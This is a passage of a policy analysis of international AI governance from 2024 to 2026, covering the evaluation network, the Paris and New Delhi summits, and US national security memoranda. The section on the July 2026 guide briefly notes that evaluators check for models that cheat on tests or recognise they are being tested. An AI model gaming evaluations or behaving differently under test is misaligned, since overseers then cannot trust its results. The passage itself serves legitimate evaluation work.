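The American change in June went further. When Howard Lutnick replaced the US institute with CAISI, he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the new centre much of the old one's testing work, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gave CAISI the tasks of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Both tasks fit poorly with membership of a cooperative network that includes the European Union, which regulates American technologies.

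The Network took longer to change its name. In July 2025 the head of the South Korean institute said that the members had discussed a new name in Vancouver, after the British and American institutes changed theirs, but that some had opposed it (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). In December, in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) had seen a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus".

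The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science to keep up with the technology. Those reasons support adding "measurement" to the name, but the British and American precedents better explain why "safety" was removed. Britain, which had been due to take over the Network's leadership from the United States, also became its coordinator.

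By then the Network had settled into a routine of meeting alongside larger events:

| Date | Place | Held alongside | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Second joint test |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | ICML, a machine learning conference | Third joint test and the agenda on synthetic content |
| December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS, an AI research conference | New name, with Britain as coordinator |
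| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | Planned talks on priorities, after a document on points of consensus |
| July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | First best-practice guide |

### Eight agreements and five open questions

The members published the results of their San Diego discussions on 13 February 2026. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed on eight points:

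- Decide what a test is for before designing or running it.
- Be open about methods, so that others can repeat the test.
- Match the effort put into getting good results from the model to the purpose of the test.
- Check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- Describe each test separately in the report.
- Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
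- State the uncertainty, and test under realistic conditions.
- Consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

Several of these come directly from the joint exercises. The second reflects the weeks spent on Singapore's maths score, and the eighth is the main finding of the second exercise. The list is sensible but modest, and most experimental scientists would already agree with the first seven.

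Members had not agreed on what evaluators should prioritize with limited money and staff, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible a standard report should be, or how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. They also left open whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm.

Some members later offered their own answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on finished applications, because these are what people use. That would suit the asylum software, where an error might come from the translation tool rather than the model that produces the score. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends sharing enough detail for others to understand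 and trust a result. The Canadians would still withhold material such as datasets on chemical weapons, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advised evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, and to begin with cheap tests.

The French advice returns to part of the joint statement on risk that the members issued in San Francisco. They wrote there that an assessment should lead directly to safeguards, include people whom the system might affect, and continue after release. The eight points of 2026 include none of this. The earlier document is about assessing risk and the later one is about running tests, and the members have not withdrawn the earlier one. Still, the change of subject is noticeable because the group originally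 had "safety" in its name.

### The guide of July 2026

The first best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out around the Seoul meeting. It is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models for companies and governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports broad agreement at that summer's international meetings that independent evaluation is needed beyond the safety institutes.

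The guide covers tests that software marks automatically. Its most useful advice is that evaluators should divide the questions into separate sets, to avoid tuning a test until the model does well. They try things out on two to five questions, adjust their prompts and settings on roughly 70 to 80% of the rest, and keep the remainder for the final score. They shouldn't look at that last set while they are still adjusting, because they may find wording that happens to suit those questions and mistake the higher score for ability.

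Other advice comes from the joint exercises. Evaluators should begin with small runs to catch faults, record everything the model wrote and whether its safeguards were on, and check AI judges against human ones. They should also watch for models that cheat, perhaps by looking up the answers online, and for signs that a model has recognised the test.

The guide does not cover tests of safeguards or of agents, although the members had run joint exercises on both. It also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do, and studies of whether a model makes people better at a task, which is the crucial question about biological weapons. It does not explain how to interpret results. The members may cover some of these topics later, and they plan to turn to agents next.

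The guide also contains no procedure for testing a model in more than one language, although the members had agreed five months earlier that evaluators should consider this. It does not mention human rights or international law. It uses hiring software as an example, explaining that an employer might want to avoid missing strong candidates or to filter out weak ones, but does not mention discrimination, the obvious legal risk of such software.

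### American values

The United States published its own account of the February document in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST said that CAISI took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

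In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), the same ten members had set out to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" and linked that work to human wellbeing and peace. Every government pursues its interests in an international body, and at the San Francisco meeting American politicians had already talked about keeping China from writing the rules. But now the agency doing the technical work gave national advantage as its purpose.

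The eight points contain no such language, so the other nine members did not agree to it. It still matters for human rights because each administration decides what "American values" are, though they may well include free speech and privacy. Human rights law gives Kenya, France and the United States obligations that they can hold one another to, at least under the treaties that all three have ratified. The 2024 mission statement left those obligations out, which made it easier for a member to substitute its own values.

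### Whether the narrower focus saved the Network

All ten founding members still belonged to the Network in July 2026. This had been uncertain because the new administration in Washington disliked foreign regulation and the word "safety". The United States hosted the San Diego meeting, and its draft guidelines on automated tests became the main basis for the Network's guide. The Network's new focus on measurement gave the United States work it wanted to lead and kept the other members in contact with the government that oversees most of the leading developers. This focus probably made it easier for the United States to stay, though nobody has shown that it would have left otherwise.

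Measurement is also worthwhile because laws that depend on test results need tests that produce the same result when repeated. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so methods agreed in a voluntary network can support binding rules.

Some of the narrowing predates December 2025. The members chose the first exercise for its lessons about method and used benchmarks they knew were out of date. Their original documents, written under the Biden administration, omitted human rights.

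But the Network appears to have run no joint exercise since July 2025. Although their samples were small, those exercises produced the most useful evidence in its record, showing that safeguards weaken in some languages and that AI judges miss it. The members have since moved from testing models together to advising others on how to test them, and their advice does not extend to deciding whether a result is acceptable. The new focus kept the group together largely by avoiding that decision, which its members would have found hard to agree on.

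The Network's members could test in several languages without agreeing on it. They have already endorsed the principle and run such tests twice, with Kenya and Singapore contributing expertise that the American and British institutes lacked. A second guide on multilingual testing would do more for equal treatment than restoring the old name.

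## The Paris and New Delhi summits

The members of the Network presented their second joint test in Paris in February 2025, during a summit that was mostly about other subjects. President Emmanuel Macron of France had named it the AI Action Summit, and by "action" he chiefly meant getting people and businesses to use AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says that he wanted to convey optimism rather than concern about risk, and that the main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, and Ursula von der Leyen presented a European programme worth €200 billion, three quarters of it from companies and investors.

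The dangers of frontier AI came up mainly at the roughly 100 side events. Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had them ready, but CSIS observed that none presented its framework at the summit; they showed new products instead.

### The Paris statement

Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the text that most of the governments endorsed. Their priorities included narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, limiting AI's environmental costs and preparing for changes in the job market. They backed a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. The statement does not include the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by this date. Like the earlier declarations, it creates no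 legal duty.

The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based". They also called for a global reflection on several questions, among them "respect of international laws including humanitarian law and human rights law". No other declaration in the series refers to international law so broadly.

But the signatories only listed international law as a subject to think about, together with linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They did not undertake to obey it, or even affirm that it applies to AI. The mention of humanitarian law is odd, because a note at the top limits the statement to civil uses of AI. A government using AI to select targets could endorse the text without conceding anything about that use.

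About 60 governments signed, including those of China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom did not.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross, gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that the government still intended to legislate on AI (Twycross, 2025). PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that a British official had also complained about wording that Britain could not get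 changed.

Few people outside the government found this explanation convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was hard to tell what in the statement the government objected to. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought the refusal to sign put Britain's reputation for trustworthy AI at risk. Downing Street said the decision was "not about the US". UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

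The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors. CSIS reports that the US government disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. There is no sign that either government refused because of the passages on human rights or international law.

### Vance's case against safety-led regulation

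JD Vance, the US vice president, told the leaders in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he says that American AI would remain the world standard and other countries' preferred choice, that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should create jobs for American workers. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* picked out his line that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

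His economic argument was that restrictions protect large, established companies from smaller ones that can't afford lawyers. He cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and said some small firms had blocked European users rather than pay to comply with it. He then attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation". He argued that stopping a predator from reaching a child online was different from stopping adults from reading an opinion their government thought false. He warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also warned against buying cheap AI from authoritarian states. According to the German broadcaster DW, he thought those states would use it to take control of a country's information infrastructure.

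Macron answered that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", since people will not adopt a technology they do not trust, but he also called for less red tape. Von der Leyen spoke straight after Vance, who had already left, and she too talked mainly about investment. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift between a hands-off United States, a strict Europe and a China that was expanding AI through state-backed companies. That was true of their laws, but on the subject of the summit, CSIS thought Vance plainly agreed with Macron about playing down rights and risks in favour of opportunity. Macron presented the European model as one that protects intellectual property, creativity and children, and did not mention the fundamental rights on which the EU had based its AI policy since 2020.

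Vance had a reasonable point about small firms and the GDPR, which applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data. His argument is much weaker against rules on catastrophic risk. The safety promises made in Seoul, and the Californian law that followed them, apply to a small number of very large developers, so they place little burden on start-ups. Neither of the European laws he criticised was written to deal with catastrophic risk.

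He also made a human rights argument, though he did not describe it as one. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression, and a state that makes platforms remove lawful opinions may well violate it. The Covenant also protects privacy, but he treated the law that protects it only as a cost to business. When rights compete, the test under human rights law is whether a restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The leaders did not discuss this, though it would have been useful at a summit where about 60 governments were ready to sign a statement on "human rights based" AI.

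### New Delhi

India, which had co-hosted the Paris summit, held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was the fourth summit in the series and the first in the Global South. It ended with a "$200 billion boost" in investment. The organisers arranged the discussions around seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

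The declaration consists largely of governments taking note of projects that others may join if they wish. The main ones are:

- The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on giving more countries access to basic AI resources.
- The Global AI Impact Commons, through which countries can copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere.
- The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice.
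- The International Network of AI for Science Institutions, for pooling research capacity.

The Embassy of India, Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times. It does not mention human rights or international law, and it does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". Its passage on trustworthy AI recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

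The endorsers promised to respect national sovereignty, and the charter is to respect national laws. These commitments are legitimate, since sovereignty is a principle of international law. But human rights law exists partly to limit sovereignty, by making a government's treatment of its own people a matter for other states. A text that mentions sovereignty and omits rights is easier to accept for a government that uses AI to watch its critics, though that government is still bound by any treaty it has ratified.

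The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) is a draft that officials circulated to member states on 10 February, and it is almost identical to the final text. European governments therefore had at least a week's notice that the declaration contained nothing on rights, and the omission was not the result of last-minute bargaining. Some governments may have asked unsuccessfully for a reference to rights, since the draft was already a revised one. Most European governments still endorsed the declaration, as did the EU.

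### Who endorsed it

By 21 February, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The 91 are 89 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They include both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. Twelve African countries endorsed the declaration, compared with three at Bletchley. Nigeria endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not this one.

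| Text | Governments behind it | Human rights | International law | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | Yes, on weapons | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60, the EU and the African Union | Yes | Yes, as a subject for reflection | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 and the EU | No | No | Yes | Yes |

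The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, the two that omit international law. The table suggests that the summits reached their widest agreements by using their weakest wording, though four documents are too few to prove this, and the reported American objections to the Paris statement were about other issues.

The American endorsement was consistent with the country's earlier opposition to international rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The New Delhi text contains no call for such governance, and it omits most of what Washington had reportedly disliked in Paris. China had less reason to hesitate. In Paris its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, had offered to work with other countries on AI security, PYMNTS reported, and the New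 Delhi emphasis on development and sovereignty fits China's usual diplomatic position.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing the Paris statement, which it had considered unclear about global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration is vaguer about governance and does not mention national security. Britain may have stopped expecting much from these texts. But it made the same choice as the United States at both summits, and its stated reasons explain only the first.

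### The companies' new promises

In New Delhi, AI companies made two voluntary promises of their own, called the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes the first, under which companies will help provide evidence on how people use AI in practice. The second is about testing how well AI systems work in different languages and cultural settings.

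These commitments are useful. Governments can't plan for changes in employment without knowing which tasks people use AI for, and the companies have most of that information. The promise on languages addresses the main finding of the Network's multilingual tests. It could help people like the asylum applicant if developers test dialects as well as standard languages.

The New Delhi commitments are also much easier to keep than the Seoul promise to halt a model whose risks remain intolerable, because none of them could stop a product. The Seoul commitments remain in place, but the New Delhi summit did nothing to help governments hold companies to them.

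### How the subject changed

The summits gradually moved away from catastrophic risk. Leaders in Seoul had already given innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety. France then dropped "safety" from the summit's title, and India replaced "action" with "impact". Each host chose themes that suited its interests. Britain had a new testing institute to promote, France wanted investors, and India wanted AI that its people could afford and use in their own languages.

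The larger guest list also helped shift the agenda from safety toward access. Governments with little computing power and no frontier developer have more to gain from discussing access to AI than from discussing when OpenAI should pause development. The change of government in the United States, which oversees most of the leading developers, added to the pressure. After January 2025, a summit focused on safety risked having no senior American official attend, or having one attend and attack it.

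Fewer people were also calling for the summits to do the technical work. Much of that work had moved to the Network and the *International AI Safety Report*, both of which continued.

### Whether the series lost its purpose

Critics argue that the summits paid less attention to the danger from AI as it grew. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called Paris a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign a statement it considered vague and unambitious. CSIS found that many civil society organisations that were enthusiastic after Bletchley had become extremely disappointed. Some European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate on the United Nations and other existing bodies. This complaint is telling because the summits were supposed to improve on those bodies by bringing the right people together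 to discuss one urgent subject.

The opposing view is that the original subject was too narrow. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the move away from "AI safety", although it too said that governments had wasted the chance to agree on rules. The hosts could fairly claim that a technology used everywhere should not be left to the 28 countries Britain chose to invite. The civil society letter of 2023 had made a similar complaint about Bletchley.

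But the people who signed that letter did not get the action on present harms they had asked for. The later summits focused on investment and access instead of catastrophic risk. The New Delhi declaration contains less about present harms than the Bletchley declaration, which at least mentioned bias and privacy, so in that respect the change of focus helped neither side of the 2023 argument.

One defence of the silence in New Delhi is that existing law is enough. An article from Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, published by eTrade for all, correctly points out that rules on human rights, data, trade and war already cover many of AI's effects on society. A summit does not need to re-enact those rules. But they are weak on proof, as the asylum example showed, and an "impact" summit would have been a natural place for governments to agree on disclosure.

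Including more countries was a gain and did not require dropping safety. Poorer countries are in some ways more exposed to AI risks than rich ones. In November 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said that models come from a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere". He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

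He was speaking before a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados had called for 23 November in Bridgetown, outside the main series. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and also planned a session on access and linguistic diversity. They did not plan to negotiate a text. By then 32 states and the European Commission had also signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, and 17 states and ten developers had endorsed another call from a summit hosted by Macron. Governments were still interested in catastrophic risk, but they had started to address it outside the main series in smaller groups, including one convened by Macron, who had turned the series towards investment.

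### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The theme of the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It expects the main event to cost around 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

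Swiss officials have raised hopes that the 2027 summit will address both human rights and international law. When Switzerland confirmed in New Delhi that it would host, they said the summit would be a platform to highlight "the importance of international law and fundamental rights", according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. In July 2026 a Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, spoke at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance on behalf of about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he wanted AI "firmly anchored" in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance as a threat. He also wanted the summit to address developing countries' participation.

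The official plans published that August are more cautious. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the two priorities as prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is back, at least in the wording, but neither this page nor the government's announcement two days earlier mentions human rights or international law.

The organisers can still add them, since they describe the framework as open and plan a series of preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society can make proposals. An earlier consultation by the ICT4Peace Foundation and GenAI Zürich received 55 written submissions. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador involved in the preparations, wants to build on the outcomes of all four previous summits (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). For rights and law,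 that would mean returning to the Paris text, which the United States did not sign, rather than starting from New Delhi's.

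## The US memorandum on AI and national security: from Biden's order to its repeal

The United States declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, but less than four months earlier it had gone further on human rights and international law. On 24 October 2024, four weeks before the San Francisco meeting, President Biden issued NSM-25, his memorandum on AI and national security. In a fact sheet published the same day, the White House wrote that the US government would work with allies on a "stable, responsible, and rights-respecting governance framework". The framework's purpose, which the United States has stated nowhere else as clearly, was to ensure that people develop and use AI in ways that "adhere to international law while protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms".

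*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) called for a framework for international governance that respects human rights. That passage mentioned international law only as the basis of institutions in which the United States should take part. The memorandum did, however, firmly instruct American agencies to follow international law.

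### What Biden ordered

The main purpose of NSM-25 was to keep the United States ahead in AI and speed its adoption by defence and intelligence agencies. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes it as nearly 40 pages long and concerned mostly with frontier models. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, counted 22 uses of "human rights" in the memorandum. He wrote in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that such language might make readers forget that the point was to build AI into military, intelligence and police work.

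Section 4.2(b) required agencies to develop and use AI consistently with "international law and treaty obligations, including international humanitarian and human rights law". The rule applied to the intelligence agencies, and to other agencies when they used AI as part of a national security system, meaning a computer system for intelligence, military or similar work. The president's own office was exempt. The section named two specific branches of international law, although Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, wrongly criticised the memorandum in Just Security for naming none. He also wanted it to include the law on when states may go to war, international criminal law and environmental law.

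The section turned duties the United States already had under treaties it had ratified into a presidential instruction about AI, which an agency's lawyers could quote to colleagues who wanted to buy or deploy a system. It created no new international duties, and people outside the government could not enforce the instruction because Biden included the usual clause ruling that out.

Biden also wanted the United States to develop and use AI jointly with "select allies and partners". He gave the Defense Department 150 days, until 23 March 2025, to study whether this was feasible. The study was to list possible partner countries, forums for approaching them, ideas for joint projects, ways of testing classified systems together and existing agreements to build on. None of these items concerned a partner's human rights record. Separately, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were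 to review their own policies for conflicts between their use of AI and the country's international legal obligations.

Biden told the US AI Safety Institute to lead voluntary tests of frontier models and, "as appropriate", to include risks to human rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The institute already had this instruction when it joined the San Francisco statements that left out human rights.

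### The strategy due on 21 February 2025

In section 5, Biden gave the State Department 120 days to work with five other bodies, including the Defense Department and USAID, and write a strategy for advancing international AI norms. The strategy was to cover dealings with allies, competitors, the United Nations and the G7. The norms were to match, as closely as possible, American policy and existing texts such as the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima code and a political declaration on military AI. For national security uses, the strategy had to promote compliance with "applicable international law".

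Alston & Bird's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI* gives the deadline as 21 February 2025. Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January, so the task passed to his State Department. CSIS had warned in October that many of the deadlines would fall under a new president whoever won the election.

The State Department does not appear to have published any strategy. Biden had not told it to publish one, so officials may have written one for internal use, but this is unlikely. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, one of the texts the norms were supposed to match. Three days later, he told officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). USAID was being dismantled. Ten days before the deadline, JD Vance told the leaders in Paris that he had not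 come to talk about AI safety.

A strategy might not have achieved much anyway. The Center for Data Innovation's *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024) called this part of the memorandum "more aspirational than practical", because American statements were unlikely to sway China, whose loans and infrastructure mattered more in poorer countries. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the United States talked a lot about norms while China offered developing countries skills and equipment. His colleague Geoffrey Gertz, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), noted that American limits on chip exports had made several countries wonder whether Washington meant to decide alone who got advanced AI. These are good reasons to offer other countries more than principles, but the principles could still have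 been useful, particularly with allies, who were the main intended partners.

### What the companion framework prohibited

The detailed rules were in a second document of the same date, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered AI of every kind, not only frontier models, and senior officials could amend it more easily than the memorandum. Agencies were not to use AI in any way that violated domestic or international law. They were also not to use it with the intent or purpose of doing any of nine things:

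- Profiling or tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional or other legal rights.
- Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer.
- Unlawfully disadvantaging people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion, disability or similar characteristics.
- Inferring someone's emotional state, unless there was a lawful and justified reason.
- Inferring someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone.
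- Estimating civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight.
- Making the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum.
- Issuing intelligence reports that rested solely on AI without warning the reader.
- Removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them.

Several of these prohibitions are conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties if it tested the system and supervised it properly. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and the framework added a rule about how carefully an agency had to check the software used for the estimate.

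Other uses were "high-impact", which meant that agencies could go ahead but had to take extra precautions. The category covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, human rights, privacy or safety, among other things. Examples included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and influencing an asylum decision. The main checks were:

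- Write an assessment of the system's purpose, benefits, risks and data, and do not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks.
- Test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have people who did not develop it evaluate it.
- Look for large differences in performance between demographic groups, and reduce unlawful discrimination.
- Train the operators, including in how to avoid relying on the system too much.
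- Make particular people accountable for decisions, and let staff report misuse.
- Keep monitoring the system after deployment.

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin applying these checks.

### The asylum software under the framework

Suppose a US agency ran the asylum software described earlier as part of a national security system. It could not let the software refuse an application, because AI was not to "render a final determination" on asylum. But the software only gives caseworkers a score, so the prohibition would not apply, even if they nearly always followed the score.

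The rules for high-impact AI would have helped more. The agency would have had to check whether the software's data covered the range of inputs it would receive in use, which should include dialects. It would also have had to compare the software's accuracy across demographic groups and warn caseworkers against trusting it too much. An agency that did this properly would probably have found the error.

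The applicant, however, might never have learned about the score. Under the framework, federal employees were to receive notice when AI had informed an adverse decision about their employment and, where practicable, a way to dispute it, but asylum applicants got neither. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote in Just Security that the civilian rules on AI did provide for notice and redress, and called their absence here "a huge hole". The framework had the same weakness as the general human rights treaties, even though it was written specifically for AI.

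### Waivers and secrecy

An agency's chief AI officer could also waive one or more of the checks for a particular system by finding in writing that a check would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably hold up critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, could not delegate the decision, and had to inform the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Agencies were to publish the number of waivers each year. Waivers did not apply to the nine prohibitions.

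ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise* reported that the ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected to letting agencies "police themselves". Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, objected that intelligence agencies could oversee their own waivers without an outside board. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, said the public would not know which programmes came under these rules and which under the civilian ones.

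They also found the prohibitions narrow. Patel and Toomey both singled out the word "solely" in the rule on profiling people for exercising their rights, because an agency can usually point to another reason for watching a protester. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an expert annotation of the memorandum, also calls some prohibitions too narrow but praises the requirement for unclassified reports.

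The administration could reply that agencies cannot publish details of every intelligence system, and that they did have to publish some reports and count their waivers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former Biden White House official, thought the two documents went a lot further in protecting people than they had to. But secrecy does not explain the lack of outside oversight, since outsiders with security clearance can review classified programmes. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had also worked in the White House, noted that Biden had required reports to himself and his national security adviser but none to Congress. She wanted several agencies to review high-impact uses together. Patel suggested modelling outside review on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an existing federal body. Either proposal would have met much of the objection without exposing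 secrets.

### The fear of moving too slowly

Other critics worried that the rules would hold agencies back. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported responsible use but warned that China would not respect American limits, and wanted officials to keep checking that the prohibited and high-impact lists did not restrict useful work. Paul Scharre of CNAS estimated that the best American developers were perhaps 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors, but that the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI. If so, the military was getting little benefit from the American lead. Military Times' *US needs more AI investment, not just guardrails, defense experts say* (2024) quoted Matt Steckman of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, as wanting to go "way, way further" than the memorandum.

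Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, answered that safeguards would speed things up because "uncertainty breeds caution". CSIS agreed for a practical reason. Officials in large bureaucracies often avoid new technology for fear of breaking a rule they don't know about, so a clear list of what they may and may not do can make them more willing to use it. This is plausible for ordinary uses but less convincing for high-impact ones, where an agency had to complete a long list of checks before it could start and delay was partly intended.

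### What Trump put in its place

Patel had ended her comments in October 2024 by warning that nobody could be certain the rules would survive a new administration. They lasted longer than she might have expected. NSM-25 stayed formally in force for 19 months, more than 16 of them under Trump, until he rescinded it and its "associated guidance" in NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. He did not name the framework, but it is the most obvious example of such guidance. The published texts compare as follows:

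| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework, 2024 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law that agencies must follow | US law, and international law including humanitarian and human rights law | "Applicable laws, government policies, and guidance" |
| Rights | Human rights, civil rights, civil liberties and privacy | US civil liberties, the Constitution, and laws protecting "the privacy of American citizens" |
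| Prohibited uses | Nine, plus any use that violates domestic or international law | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Checks | A detailed list for high-impact uses, with waivers | Testing and security measures, with a governance policy to follow |
| Who answers for mistakes | Commanders, chief AI officers and agency boards | Commanders and heads of agencies |
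| Work with allies | Joint development, and a strategy for international norms | A strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI threats |
| Claims by individuals | None | None |

NSPM-11 does not mention human rights or international law, though it gives prominence to the Constitution, civil liberties and free speech. It comes closest to humanitarian law in stating that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", which describes a benefit of the technology rather than a duty of its users.

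The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, immediately objected to the phrase about American citizens. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that constitutional and privacy protections also cover many people in the United States who are not citizens. The phrase does not remove those protections, since a president cannot narrow the Constitution by memorandum and agencies must still follow the law. But an official who reads only the memorandum could easily think they cover only citizens. Foreigners abroad have little protection under the US Constitution, so the loss of any reference to human rights matters more for them.

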